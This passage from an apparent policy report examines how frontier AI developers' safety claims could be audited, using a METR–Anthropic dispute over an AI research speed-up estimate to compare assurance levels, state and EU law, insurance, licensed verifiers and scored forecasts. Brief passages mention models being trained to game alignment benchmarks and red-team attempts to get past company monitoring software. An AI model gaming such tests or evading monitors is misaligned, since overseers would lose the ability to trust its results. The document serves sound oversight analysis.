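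Government institutes also test models mostly by agreement with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is publicly funded, tests models before and after release and publishes selected results. It says it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. Its American counterpart signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These institutes can use classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators don't have, but under these agreements they can't force a developer to hand over a model.

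A legislature may get less access than a private evaluator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's November assessment. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that publication could help other developers. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the risk from publication was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

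Byrne's logic is sound, though each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Even METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit that risk, committee members could read the document in a supervised room and leave without a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for auditors, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

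### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors tell readers how much confidence an opinion deserves. A full audit gives more assurance than a review, which mostly involves questions and comparisons. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an opinion on a developer's safety claims deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Position in January 2026 |
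|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company more as a whole | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
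| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Andersen would have failed the AAL-4 standard at Enron, where officers hid side agreements from the firm, and any ordinary financial auditor might fail it too. After its first review of an Anthropic report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them. Its later work inside Anthropic gave it more access than AAL-1 does, but was too narrow for AAL-2 because it covered one risk rather than the whole company.

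Brundage and colleagues give as much attention to auditors' incentives as to their access. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and people to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or the reverse. They also call for standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor. Shopping can work even if nobody is dishonest. If five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of accepting a borderline claim, a developer that can sound out all five before hiring one has an 83% chance of finding at least one that will accept it.

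The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the people who wrote these proposals work for organisations that might gain from them, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company. That is a reason to look for critics outside this group, though not to dismiss the plan.

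For the factor-of-two dispute, the timing of the review mattered more than its depth. An AAL-2 auditor would have seen the private estimate, as METR did. But METR began its assessment on 12 August, two days before Anthropic published the August report. A financial auditor, by contrast, reads a company's annual accounts before they come out and can refuse to sign until the company changes a misleading sentence.

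An eleven-week review before every publication would make the reports badly out of date. A reviewer could probably compare just the public and private versions in a few days, and that comparison would have been enough to catch this problem.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to state their conditions and lapse automatically if one fails. Anthropic could have said, for example, that its conclusion of "not yet by a factor of 2" would lapse if any leading measure passed 1.9. METR calculated 1.97 from one such measure, so the conclusion would have lapsed before it was published.

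### What the law punishes and what it tests

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for new models and say how far outside evaluators took part, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Large developers also submit summaries to the state of their assessments of risk from models they use internally.

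The Act bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1m per violation. It excuses statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and some other material, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years. State lawyers could therefore compare the redacted and full versions later, if they had reason to.

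They probably could not have punished the August sentence. It was literally true, and Anthropic could plausibly claim good faith. The Act also defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1bn of damage in a single incident, so a statement about how fast a company does research may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. Even if a case had succeeded, a $1m penalty would hardly have hurt Anthropic, which was valued at $965bn in May. It would be like fining someone worth $965,000 one dollar.

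New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days. Neither state requires developers to hire someone to test their claims, but Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An annual audit suits a company's procedures better than its models, because the company may release and retire several models between audits.

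The European Union goes further on both counts. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for an evaluator and can't find one. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

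Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine developers for violations that include giving it misleading information. A fine can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. This gives developers a strong reason to be frank, but the Commission may keep what it learns confidential.

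**Securities law** applies once a developer sells shares to the public. In the United States, buyers can sue over a material misstatement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Risk ratings are mostly opinions, which are harder to challenge, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it and a reasonable investor would therefore misunderstand it.

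A court could apply that reasoning to "not yet by a factor of 2" if the phrase appeared in an offering document that left out the company's doubts about it. Investors would also need to show that the omission was material and that they lost money, and faster research is not obviously bad for shareholders. Securities law protects the public best when shareholders share its fears, such as the fear that a safeguard doesn't work.

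No securities rule requires an independent test of a developer's safety claims, since the auditor's opinion covers the financial statements. The banks that sell the shares have some reason to ask questions, because they are also liable for misstatements unless they made a reasonable investigation. Anthropic's most direct public statement that it had met its threshold for automated research appeared in its share filing, which suggests that this kind of liability can prompt disclosure. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, so the effect of liability is hard to separate from the effect of those findings.

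### Three rivals to company-paid audits

Other proposals change the four terms more radically. The table describes typical versions of each.

| Checker | What it may see | Who pays | Who learns the result | If the developer's report is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifier | Whatever its audit requires | Usually the developer | The government, and the public if it issues a certificate | It can refuse a certificate |
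| Liability insurer | Whatever it demands before offering cover | The developer, through the premium | Usually only the two companies | It may be able to refuse a claim |
| Government tester with legal powers | Models and documents that it orders the developer to provide | Taxpayers | The government, which decides how much to publish | The government can fine the developer |

**Licensed verifiers.** A government could set the safety outcomes it wants and license private organisations to certify that developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces one version of this plan to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that legislators understand the technology less well than developers do and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They say competing verifiers could keep their standards current.

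American lawmakers have taken up the idea in several forms. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits.

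AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Competition would then reward verifiers for pleasing the companies they judge, as it once did with auditors. Legal protection makes the problem worse, because the more of it a certificate gives, the more a developer will pay for one that is easy to get. The government could counter this by assigning verifiers to developers, or by withdrawing licences from verifiers that miss serious problems, though withdrawal works slowly if the problems take years to appear.

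A licensed verifier would probably have learned of Anthropic's doubts in August, and under the FRONTIER Act it might have told federal overseers. The public would have learned of them only if the certificate rules covered misleading summaries, because a verifier checking just whether each statement was true could have passed this one.

**Insurance.** AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by getting it wrong. Suppose a policy pays up to $10bn after a catastrophe. The insurer should expect to pay $10m a year if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and $100m if it is 1%. An insurer that believes the lower figure when the higher one is right will undercharge by $90m a year, so it has good reason to spend a few million dollars finding out, whereas an auditor earns the same fee either way.

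The policy limit weakens this incentive. The insurer in the example pays $10bn whether the damage is $10bn or $50 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds the limit. Competition could also push premiums too low, because the most optimistic insurer would tend to win the customer, as the most optimistic German bank won the borrower. Insurers have never had to pay for an AI catastrophe, so they would have to base their prices almost entirely on the developer's data and expert opinion.

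Insurance does have an effective penalty for false statements, because a company that misleads its insurer about something important may have no cover when it needs it. Anthropic would therefore have had good reason to show an insurer its private estimate. But a speed-up of 1.9 instead of 2.1 would barely have changed the expected claims in a one-year policy. The insurer would also have had no duty to tell anyone else, so the August sentence would most likely have stayed as it was.

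**Government testing.** An official tester with legal powers doesn't need the developer's permission or money. It can decide how hard to push a model and which version to test, so it could settle many of the arguments over elicitation that developers now settle themselves. The main doubts are about expertise and politics. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and an agency under such a government might not test very hard. A government might also be tempted to find fault with a company it was quarrelling with. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic lost federal business after refusing to allow some uses of its models.

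Testing a model would not have resolved the factor-of-two dispute, because a model's score doesn't show how fast the company is improving. The agency would have had to demand the company's records, which the EU's AI Office can do. If the office had obtained the private version in August, it would have known then what the public learned in November, and would have had to decide whether to disclose it.

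### A common way to state an estimate

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers is premature. An accountant can check a firm's profit because every firm has to calculate it by roughly the same rules. AI developers, by contrast, don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.

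The factor-of-two dispute supports this view. METR could criticise Anthropic's wording but could not call it false, and no rule required the company to choose a more informative phrase.

A common reporting format could require three numbers for any measured threshold: a central estimate, a range, and the probability that the developer has already crossed it. It could also reserve the words "not yet" for cases where the developer is at least 90% confident. If the error in the estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, a company could then say "not yet by a factor of 2" only if its central estimate was below

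2 − 1.28 × 0.3 = 1.62

But a company with a central estimate of 1.97 could say it only if its standard deviation was less than about 0.023, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic would have had to report in August that it might already have crossed the line. This proposal would have changed the public statement more directly than any other discussed so far. It needs no new inspector, though someone would have to check that the company published the same numbers it used internally.

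Anthropic might object that the figures were commercially sensitive. That objection would be more convincing for the underlying measurements than for the overall estimate, because the company had already told its rivals that it was below two. Saying that the estimate was close to two would have revealed a little more, but much less than METR published in November.

A standard format can't make the numbers accurate. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies have trained their models to do well on the alignment benchmarks they report. Requiring every developer to publish the same metric would give them all a reason to train for it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says that embedded evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access. If an outsider can repeat a measurement with new questions, training for the old ones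 helps less.

### Forecasts with a score

A developer could also state in advance what it expects a test to show, and let outsiders score the forecast. This would extend the backtesting of banks to estimates that come with probabilities. One suitable measure is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

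The score rewards honesty. If a developer really believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, it expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A developer that believes the probability is 46% expects a score of 0.248 if it says so. If it says 10% in order to sound reassuring, it expects 0.378.

A single forecast proves little, as the factor-of-two dispute shows. Suppose that in August Anthropic had forecast whether METR's main analysis of its index would put the speed-up above 2. The result was 1.9, so the reassuring forecast of 10% would have scored better than the honest 46%, with a squared error of 0.01 against 0.21. A question about METR's overall judgement, which was "about 2", would have had no clear answer.

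Luck matters less over many forecasts. Suppose a developer assigns a 10% probability to each of 20 unwelcome results. If 10% is the right figure, five or more of those results will occur only 4% of the time. If the developer shaded its forecasts and the right figure is 25%, five or more will occur about 59% of the time. So 20 forecasts would expose this degree of bias slightly more often than not, provided the results were independent, which the results of several tests of the same model would not be.

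Outsiders should choose the questions, because a developer could build an excellent record by forecasting things it already knows. If a developer considered a forecast commercially sensitive, it could give METR a dated copy to keep sealed until the result came in. In the factor-of-two dispute, the public would have learned nothing from a sealed forecast in August, but the company might have written the August sentence more carefully if it had known its private probability would become public in November.

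No one can score a forecast of catastrophe in time for the score to be useful, but many claims about safeguards could be checked within weeks. Before METR's staff member tried to get past Anthropic's monitoring software in March, and before the similar exercise at OpenAI in October, each company could have recorded its estimate of the probability that the attackers would find a serious new weakness. If both had said 20%, and the weaknesses that METR reported counted as serious, each would have had a Brier score of 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 that a company with no idea would have got by saying 50%.
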